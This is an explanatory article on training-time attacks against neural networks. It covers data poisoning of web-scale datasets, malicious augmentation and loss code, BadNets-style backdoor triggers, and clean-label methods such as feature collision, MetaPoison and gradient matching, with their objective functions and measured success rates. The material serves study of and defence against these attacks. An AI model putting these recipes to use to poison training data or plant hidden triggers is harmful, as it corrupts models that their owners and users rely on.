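# Attacks on neural network training: poisoned data, malicious augmentation and altered loss functions

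## How does a network learn, and where can an attacker interfere?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program sets them by running examples through the network, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifting every parameter a little to shrink the gap. The finished network therefore depends on the examples, the program, and the formula that measures the gap. A training-time attack is deliberate interference with any of these. One kind, data poisoning, adds or alters training examples. Another, code poisoning, alters the training software and leaves the stored dataset untouched. In both cases the attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because its owners unknowingly introduce the damage when they train it.

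### One training step

A network that sorts photographs into classes such as "cat" and "truck" learns from training examples. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ is its label, the correct class. Training repeats the same five operations many thousands of times.

1. The program draws a batch, a small group of $B$ examples, normally at random from the dataset.
2. It augments the batch. Data augmentation means random changes to the examples, such as rotating or cropping an image, that leave the label true. The extra variety helps the network cope with photographs outside the training set.
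3. It computes the network's outputs and, from these and the labels, the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse.
4. It computes the gradient, the direction in which each parameter would have to move to increase the loss fastest.
5. It moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction.

In symbols, the loss on a batch is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

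and the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the set of all the parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on the $i$-th image, and $\ell$ is the loss function, which scores one output against one label. $L$ is the average loss over the batch, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient, with one entry for each parameter. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch.

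A toy network with a single parameter shows how a false label can misdirect this update rule. The network multiplies its input by $\theta$, the loss is the squared error $(\theta x-y)^2$, and training starts from $\theta=1$ with $\eta=0.1$. For the example $x=2$, $y=3$, the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The gradient is $2(\theta x-y)x=-4$, so the update gives $\theta=1.4$. The output rises to 2.8 and the loss falls to 0.04. If an attacker changes the label to $-3$ before this update, the gradient is 20 and the update gives $\theta=-1$. The output for the same input is then $-2$, much further from the true value of 3 than before. The calculations are correct in both cases, but nothing in the update rule distinguishes a false label from a true one.

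The first operation draws batches at random. When every batch is equally likely to be drawn, the gradient of a batch equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset, so many fast, noisy steps lead to roughly the same result as a few slow, exact ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that training software relies on this randomness but rarely tests or enforces it.

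### Four places to interfere

An attacker can interfere with the training loop at four points: the stored data, the augmentation code, the order of the batches and the loss code. Different people have access to each, and what they can see varies considerably.

The stored data is the easiest to reach, because outsiders produce so much of it. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. If a domain on the list has expired, a stranger can buy it and serve a different picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs. This attacker needs no inside knowledge, since the list is public, but cannot rewrite a caption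 or add an address. Wikipedia's volunteer editors can change the text itself, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit has to be made just before someone takes a snapshot of the site for training.

A company that sells or labels data is in a stronger position because it can choose the labels as well as the content. It typically sees only its own contribution, not the rest of the dataset or the training run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats every such source as a dependency whose content can change without notice. The change enters the dataset undetected unless the buyer's system recorded the earlier state. In other fields, the attacker supplies the example and someone else supplies the label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file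 to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then determine its label. An attacker who doesn't control the labels is limited to a clean-label attack, in which every altered example keeps a label that looks correct to a person.

Augmentation code usually comes from open-source libraries, and Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Augmentation Backdoors* that developers often insert it without reading it. A malicious routine receives each training example and returns whatever its author programmed it to return, but it has no access to the model. In its simplest form, it also changes labels, which is possible because developers commonly build augmentation as a wrapper around the whole dataset, including the labels. Inspecting the files on disk will not reveal the tampering, because it happens later, in memory.

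Shumailov and colleagues list several places where an attacker could control the order of the data: the operating system, the disk, the software that does the random sampling, the manager of distributed storage, and the code that fetches data ahead of time. For a large model, different parties may run each of these. The weaker of their two attackers knows nothing about the data in advance and has no access to the model, but can observe the batches as they pass. The attacker does not alter any images or labels.

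An attacker can also alter the code that computes the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) consider a contributor who slips a change into a shared library. This person knows the task, the likely network designs and the general kind of data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the contributor never sees the actual dataset, the training run or the resulting model. The altered code, however, runs inside the victim's training process, where it can access the model, the batch and the labels. They examined three of the most popular code collections for the PyTorch framework and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers came out, and in what arrangement), not the values. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) judge that code poisoning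 requires less access than any other way of planting a backdoor and could affect the most victims.

It is hard to say how many people have this kind of access, but Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much code is involved. They traced 48 open-source projects that AI developers use in production and found that these projects pull in 11,508 software packages. The packages total about 392 million lines, which nobody reads in full. Much of that code serves finished models and plays no part in training them, so the figure overstates the exposure of the training loop.

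An insider, or an outside firm that trains models for customers, can use all four openings and see everything. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the customer's main check on an outside firm is to measure the returned model's accuracy on data the customer has held back.

### What the attacker wants

Attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to change. An availability attack aims to make the trained model perform badly in general. A targeted attack aims to change its output on particular chosen inputs, for example one specific photograph, and to leave the rest alone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger, which might be a small white square in the corner of an image or an unusual word in a sentence. If $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters of the corrupted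 model, the attacker wants

$$f_{\theta^*}(x)=y \ \text{ on ordinary inputs,}\qquad f_{\theta^*}(x^*)=y^* \ \text{ on inputs } x^* \text{ with the trigger,}$$

where $y^*$ is the output of the attacker's choice.

An attacker's access limits the choice of goal. The outside firm in the previous example would gain little from an availability attack, because the customer would notice the poor accuracy and reject the model, whereas a model with a backdoor would pass the same check. Backdoor attackers don't always need to control the inputs the model later receives, because some triggers occur without their help. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a person's name in a film review. According to NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since somebody has to insert the trigger. This is true of triggers such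 as white squares, but too strong as a general rule.

Papers use terms differently, especially "availability". Shumailov and colleagues use it for the time and effort that training takes, so they class an attack that only slows training as an availability attack and one that ruins the model's accuracy as an "integrity" attack. Most other authors would class ruined accuracy as a loss of availability, as the definition above does. Cinà and colleagues also use the term for "sponge" poisoning, which makes the finished model slower to answer without affecting its accuracy. Before comparing two results on availability, it helps to check whether each refers to lost accuracy, slower training or slower responses.

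### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system: the training data, the network's design and, where the attack needs them, its parameters. Real attackers seldom know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they are the worst case, and a defence that withstands them should also withstand weaker attackers. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the wide range of cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the design but not the parameters.

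An attacker who cannot see the victim's model usually trains a stand-in, called a surrogate model. The attacker develops the attack on the surrogate, where every gradient is available, and hopes it also works on the victim's model. It often does, because networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar weaknesses. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks up to 2022 used surrogates.

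The term "black-box" is always incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker cannot access. Shumailov and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot see the model but handles every batch before it reaches the model, and who can train a surrogate on those batches. A stranger who owns one expired web domain is also a black-box attacker, but has far less power.

### How researchers measure success

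Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test inputs. The further an availability attack lowers clean accuracy, the more successful it is. For the other two goals, the attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, and the main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

A small recent experiment shows why one number is not enough. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 8,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In one condition, they gave up to 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In the other, they stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square onto up to 20% of the images and relabelled these as class 0.

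With a fifth of the digit labels wrong, the clean accuracy of logistic regression, one of the three classifiers, dropped from 90.05% to 83.00%, which anyone tracking accuracy would have seen. With the white square, clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, while the attack success rate across all the backdoor tests was between 96.67% and 100%. The experiment illustrates the two measures well, but it is weak evidence of how strong an attack on a modern network would be, because these were not neural networks, the trigger was in plain view, and even the lowest poisoning rate was 5%, far more than a stranger on the web could hope to control. The random wrong labels also barely affected the third classifier, a random forest, which lost at most 0.75 points, so crude label-flipping is a poor guide to what a careful availability attack can do.

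Papers measure attack success differently, which matters when comparing their results. Khan and Abusaqer counted only images whose true class was not already 0. Rance and colleagues report "trigger accuracy", and their untouched MNIST model scores 9.84% on it, presumably because about a tenth of the digits are zeros anyway. A low success rate may therefore not be evidence that an attack worked.

The remaining measure, robust accuracy, is the network's accuracy on test inputs that an adversary has altered within a stated limit.

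### Adversarial examples and the methods named after them

An adversarial example is an input with a slight change that makes a model get it wrong. The change happens after training, to the input alone, so this is not a training-time attack. Many training-time attacks borrow its mathematics, however. *Parseval Networks* (2017) gives the standard definition, which in the notation above reads

$$\tilde{x}=\underset{\tilde{x}\,:\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y\big).$$

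The formula means that we take the input $\tilde{x}$ with the highest loss among all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ (epsilon) of the original $x$. The subscript $p$ denotes how distance is measured. The most common choice for images is $p=\infty$, which means that no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon=8$, each pixel may change by at most 8. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the limit is meant to keep the two images looking alike.

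Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a real network, but a single step gets surprisingly close:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It resembles the training update, with three changes. It takes the gradient with respect to the input $x$ instead of the parameters $\theta$, which stay fixed. It adds the step instead of subtracting it, to raise the loss. It also keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so even pixels with small entries move by the full $\epsilon$.

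Adversarial training turns this into a defence. The program computes new adversarial examples as the network changes, gives them the correct labels, and trains on them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls training on random noise of the same size "very inefficient" by comparison, because a random change rarely points in the harmful direction. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences against adversarial examples that have remained effective, though it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. "Adversarial augmentation" generally means a related method, in which the program searches for the rotations, crops or colour changes that the network handles worst instead of choosing them at random.

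In both names, "adversarial" refers to an opponent that the trainer invents to make the model more robust. A real attacker can exploit the same techniques by planting a backdoor through an augmentation routine, adding adversarial examples to a dataset as poison, or trying to corrupt the data used for adversarial training. A paper with "adversarial augmentation" in its title may therefore describe either an attack or a defense.

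### From spam filters to deep networks

The first attacks of this kind targeted systems other than neural networks. In 2006, several groups showed how to mislead security software that learned from network traffic, including a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, another attack targeted spam filters. The attacker sent spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, and a filter that learned from it began to block legitimate mail. Each of these attacks relied on a clever idea specific to the system it targeted.

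Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced ingenuity with calculus. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. Their attacker adds one training point $x_c$ with a fixed wrong label and asks where to put it so as to do the most harm:

$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\big).$$

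The sum is the loss on $m$ separate validation examples, with labels $y_k$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the extra point included. This makes the attack a nested optimisation problem, in which the victim minimises a loss over the training data and the attacker chooses that data to maximise a loss on other examples. Biggio and colleagues began with a copy of a genuine example and flipped its label. They then computed which small change to the image would raise the validation loss, applied it, retrained, and repeated the process until the loss stopped rising.

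They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images at a time. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. As the attack modified the image, a 7 labelled as a 1 slowly and visibly straightened until it looked rather like a 1. One poisoned image in a hundred is a large share by today's standards. The attacker also knew the whole training set, which the paper calls "generally, an unrealistic assumption". It suggests using a surrogate dataset from the same source instead.

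Deep networks made the calculation harder. When one training point moves, the solution of a support vector machine shifts smoothly, and a formula predicts the shift. No such formula exists for a network with millions of parameters, and retraining it after every small adjustment to the poison would take far too much computation, so attackers needed approximations or simpler tricks. Cinà and colleagues date both targeted and backdoor attacks to 2017, the year of BadNets, the best-known early backdoor. Attacks on loss code, data order and augmentation followed between 2020 and 2022.

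In other respects, deep networks made attacks easier. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*: networks need datasets too large for anyone to inspect, and they have enough capacity to memorise a few odd examples without getting noticeably worse at everything else. An attacker who wants to hide something in a model needs that second property, although it is an obstacle for one who wants to ruin the model.

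## How does a poisoned example change what a model does?

A training example, poisoned or clean, affects a model only through its gradient, which shifts each parameter slightly. The effect of a poisoned example depends on how its shifts combine with those from the clean examples. This is easy to work out by hand for a model with one parameter.

### One bad point among ten

Take nine identical training points at $x=1$, $y=1$, and a model that predicts $\theta x$, a straight line through the origin. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error, $\sum_i(\theta x_i-y_i)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

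$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

For the nine clean points this is $9/9=1$, a perfect fit. Now an attacker adds a tenth point at $x=3$, $y=-3$:

$$\theta=\frac{9\cdot(1)(1)+(3)(-3)}{9\cdot 1^2+3^2}=\frac{9-9}{9+9}=0.$$

The model now predicts 0 for every input. The poisoned point can offset all nine clean points because its gradient grows with its distance from the origin. At the old slope of 1, the clean points have zero gradient and the poisoned point has a gradient of $2(\theta x-y)x=36$, so training lowers the slope. It stops at 0, where the clean points contribute $-2$ each, for a total of $-18$, and the poisoned point contributes $+18$.

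This slope fits none of the ten points. The model can't fit both rules, so its slope is a compromise between them, and anyone who checks its predictions at $x=1$ will see that something is wrong.

Suppose the model has a second parameter and predicts $\theta_1x+\theta_2x^2$. With $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=-1$, it gives $2-1=1$ at $x=1$ and $6-9=-3$ at $x=3$, so all ten errors are zero. Testing the model at $x=1$ now reveals nothing wrong, but at $x=3$ it gives the attacker's answer. Its predictions between these points also change. At $x=2$, the clean line gives 2 and the new curve gives 0. A poisoned example can therefore change the model's output on nearby inputs too, even if they never appeared in the training data.

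A large network has millions of spare parameters, which give it the capacity to memorise that Zhao and colleagues describe. Poison that would ruin a simple model tends to add a second behaviour to the network without changing its ordinary accuracy. Attackers who want to ruin a deep network's general accuracy often alter the entire dataset. The random forest tested by Khan and Abusaqer shows the same pattern, although it is not a neural network. Wrong labels barely affected it, but it gave the attacker's answer on every digit that contained the trigger, at all three poisoning rates.

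### BadNets: a trigger and a changed label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside firm for training. Because the customer has fixed the design, a dishonest firm can't attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the output. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the customer's network could learn from altered data both to do its normal task and to change its output when the trigger appears.

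The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, changes its label, and adds the copies to the dataset before training. In tests on the MNIST digits, the trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The tests covered all 90 ways of relabeling one digit as another, and also a rule that relabeled every triggered digit as the next one up.

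With the single-pixel trigger, the 90 one-to-one attacks raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Under the next-digit rule, the clean error was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of an honestly trained network, and the attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The network still has to read the digit to add one to it, so the trigger switches the network to a different rule instead of forcing a fixed answer.

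To see why clean accuracy survives, split the training loss into its two parts. With $N$ clean examples and $P$ poisoned ones, where $x_j^*$ is an image with the trigger and $y_j^*$ its false label, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N+P}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{P}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j^*),y_j^*\big)\right].$$

The two sums conflict only where the network cannot distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner was dark in every clean image. A dark pixel has the value zero, so training can adjust a weight that multiplies it to fit the poisoned images without changing the output for clean ones. The first layer of their trained network contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger, and a customer who tests only on clean images never activates them.

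The second experiment used 8,612 photographs containing US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack relabelled stop signs as speed limits. It succeeded on 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs respectively. Average accuracy on images without triggers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network trained on unpoisoned data. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop isn't visible in the average, but a customer who checked each class separately would have noticed it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

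The backdoor partly survived retraining on another country's traffic signs. After its last layers were retrained on clean images of Swedish signs, the backdoored network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

These attackers controlled the training run, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change its settings to make the attack work. They also used a lot of poisoned data, and called 10% of the training set a small share. The false labels are another weakness, since anyone who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would see the mistake. The attack also requires someone to put the sticker on the sign. Later researchers attempted the harder task of making a network misclassify one particular, unaltered photograph by training it on images that all look normal and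 have correct labels.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already treated poisoning a support vector machine as one optimisation problem inside another. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the version for a deep network and a single target photograph $x_t$, which the attacker wants the network to place in the wrong class $y^*$. The attacker may add a small change $\Delta_i$ to each of $P$ training images out of $N$:

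$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\Delta)}(x_t),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

with $\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ for the $P$ poisoned images and $\Delta_i=0$ for the others. The expression on the right is ordinary training by the victim, who minimises the loss on whatever data arrive. The one on the left is the attacker's goal, the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained network puts $x_t$ in class $y^*$. The labels $y_i$ stay correct throughout. The share $P/N$ is the poison budget.

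The attacker's choice $\Delta$ is hard to optimize because it affects the goal only through $\theta^*$, the outcome of a full training run. To find out whether a pixel should be lighter or darker, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every update. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there are roughly 100,000 updates in its setting, and numerical errors accumulate with each one.

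Even an exact answer might not be much use, because the victim starts from random parameters and draws random batches, and the attacker knows neither. Images tuned perfectly to one training run could fail in the next. A practical attack therefore has to be feasible to compute and work on runs the attacker has never seen. The three best-known approximations use quite different methods.

### Feature collision

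Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the inner problem altogether. The last layer of an image classifier doesn't see pixels. It receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from them. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The attacker starts from a base image $b$, say a dog, and looks for a poisoned image $p$ that still looks like the dog but has nearly the same features as the target $t$, say a fish:

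$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish, the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A person correctly labels the result, $p$, "dog". When the last layer learns to classify $p$ as a dog, it will probably classify the fish as a dog too, because it receives almost the same input for both. The attacker is deliberately using the spill-over seen at $x=2$ in the toy example.

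The attack works extremely well when the network's features can't change, as in transfer learning where a developer takes an already trained network and trains only its last layer for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3, a large public image network, using 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the perfect success rate to the last layer having 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, which let it fit the poisoned image along with all the others.

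The attack became much weaker when training could change every layer. These tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A single poisoned frog image no longer had any effect on how the network classified a target aeroplane, because training corrected the early layers until the image's features resembled a frog's again. Shafahi and colleagues got round this by using 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. The attack then made the network misclassify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. It made the network misclassify aeroplanes as frogs 53% of the time with random targets, and 70% of the time when they chose the targets the network was least confident about.

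Even there, the victim began from a trained network and continued training for only ten epochs. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from random parameters, the attack failed at every poison budget.

### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison approximates the inner problem instead of avoiding it. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate model with parameters $\theta_0$, simulates two training steps on data that include the poisoned images $X_p$, and then measures the adversarial loss:

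$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0;X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1;X_p),$$

$$X_p\ \leftarrow\ X_p-\gamma\,\nabla_{X_p}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),\,y^*\big).$$

$L(\theta;X_p)$ is the training loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and $\gamma$ is the size of the change to the poisoned images. Two steps are few enough to trace backwards, so the last line gives the direction to change each pixel to make the model more likely to put the target in the wrong class.

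Huang and colleagues traced only two training steps out of 100,000. They argue that the first few steps contain most of the useful information, and that a longer calculation fits the poison too closely to one particular run. An earlier attempt, in 2017, traced between 60 and 200 steps and still failed on deep networks. Instead of tracing more steps, Huang and colleagues added variety by averaging the results from 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. They restarted a surrogate from new random parameters whenever it reached the end of its schedule.

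This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. When 1% of the training images were poisoned (500 of 50,000), the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network design and pair of classes. It could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, plus a small shift in colour. Success rates fell sharply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%. In the easier setting, where the victim starts from an already trained network, 25 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate.

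Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained models for customers. When they poisoned 0.5% of the training data, more than 15% of attacks succeeded. That rate is low, but the attackers knew nothing about the network or its training because the service did not reveal them.

### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues first consider an unrestricted attacker, who would add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label. At every step, the gradient of that example would push the parameters toward giving the photograph that label. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabeled photograph. But a training example affects the parameters only through its gradient, so other images with the same gradient would work just as well, even if they looked nothing like the target.

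An exact match is impractical because gradients change greatly in size during training, so the attack matches only their direction. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),y^*\big),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)\Big\rangle}{\Big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),y^*\big)\Big\|\cdot\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)\Big\|}.$$

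The first gradient is for the openly malicious example, the target with its wrong label. The second is the sum of the gradients for the $P$ poisoned images with their correct labels. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by the two gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposed. The objective $\mathcal{B}$ therefore runs from 0, when the directions match, to 2, when they are opposed. For example, a malicious gradient of $(3,4)$ and a poison gradient of $(6,8)$ give $\mathcal{B}=0$, although the second is twice as long.

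The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed at those of one network already trained on clean data. The attacker adjusts the pixels of images from class $y^*$ to reduce $\mathcal{B}$, keeping every change within $\epsilon$. The attacker doesn't simulate training, and the formula doesn't include the clean part of the dataset.

A first-order approximation shows why direction is enough. If $g$ is the gradient of the victim's training loss, one update changes the adversarial loss to

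$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)\ \approx\ \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\,g\big\rangle.$$

As long as the inner product is positive and the step is small, each update that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. Geiping and colleagues prove a precise version of this, but their proof assumes that the two gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker arranged the alignment at only one value of $\theta$, which doesn't guarantee it for the rest of the run. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. With the poison, the average alignment stayed positive in every epoch, but in a clean run it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training was moving the network away from the attacker's label.

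On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and $\epsilon=16$, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for the feature-collision objective. When the poison was computed without data augmentation, the attack succeeded every time if the victim didn't augment the images, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim did. Applying random crops and flips while computing the poison raised that rate to 91.25%.

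The larger advance was in scale. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has over a million training images. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of them with $\epsilon=8$, and the attack worked 80% of the time on a new ResNet-18. Computing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. Against Cloud AutoML, with a 0.1% budget and a much looser limit of $\epsilon=32$, the attacker's label ranked first in one run out of five and in the top five in every run.

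### How much depends on the test

Numbers like these are hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, budgets and targets. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four published attacks under their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks were feature collision and a variant called Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space. The other two were backdoors designed to avoid the false labels used in BadNets.

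All four attacks had success rates between 69% and 92% at first. When the victim used the standard optimiser and ordinary data augmentation, the rate fell from 92% to 51% for feature collision and from 88% to 19% for Convex Polytope. On a network design the attacker hadn't used, feature collision, Convex Polytope and one of the backdoors all dropped below 20%. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly damaged, including a cat that was no longer recognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target photograph, feature collision worked only 7% of the time.

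That last result matters in practice. Geiping and colleagues motivate their attack with the example of an attacker who needs a security system to pass one particular piece of luggage as safe, but a camera will rarely record the bag at exactly the angle the attacker planned for. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't run the mirror test on gradient matching, so it's unclear how much worse the attack would perform.

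They then built a common benchmark with $\epsilon=8$, random targets and mostly 100 trials per attack. It includes gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of feature collision. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Last layer only" means transfer learning on CIFAR-10, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Attack | Original conditions | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unseen networks |
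|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 1.3 | 4 | 22 | 7 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 0.7 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 2.3 | 44 | 85 | 8.5 |
| Gradient matching | – | 26 | 32 | – | – |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 2.7 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the CIFAR-10 test where models are trained from scratch, only gradient matching does much better than chance. It succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 90% in the original paper, partly because the limit on pixel changes is half as large and the figure averages over three network designs. In their own run of this benchmark, Geiping and colleagues got 45% on the design they had used to make the poison, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a dissimilar one. Computing the poison on six networks, two of each design, raised the average to about 41%. The success rate therefore falls much less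 when the attacker can guess which designs are likely to be used.

The benchmark results also cast doubt on the poison budget as a measure. When the budget stayed at 1% but the dataset size changed, success rates varied with no consistent pattern, so the success rate at 1% on one dataset is little help in predicting the rate at 1% on another.

### Easy targets, hard targets and the present state

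An attack's average success rate can be misleading. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images, trying each of the nine wrong classes eight times per image. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few image-class pairs had a rate near that. The attack worked all eight times for 58.67% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

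They then looked for a way to tell the two groups apart without carrying out an attack. Their main measure comes from clean training alone. Train $M$ networks for $N$ epochs each, test every network on the target after every epoch, and let $C$ be the number of correct answers:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{C}{M\times N}.$$

An image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is close to 1 if every network gets it right from early on. Xu and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images from each of the ten classes and ran 72,000 attacks in all. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones.

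The gap between the two groups can widen with less poison. At a 1% budget, dogs are easy targets whatever their score, with attack success rates of 96.3% and 98.8%. At a 0.1% budget, the rates are 26.3% and 66.2%.

However, the low-scoring group includes images that clean networks usually get wrong anyway. One car in the paper has a score of 0.0275, which means clean networks misclassified it about 97% of the time. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 image-and-class pairs because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. They don't mention doing so for the headline comparison, so part of the 93.83% may not be due to the attack. The score is also a weak predictor of attack success away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only $-0.144$, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200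 classes, it didn't predict success consistently.

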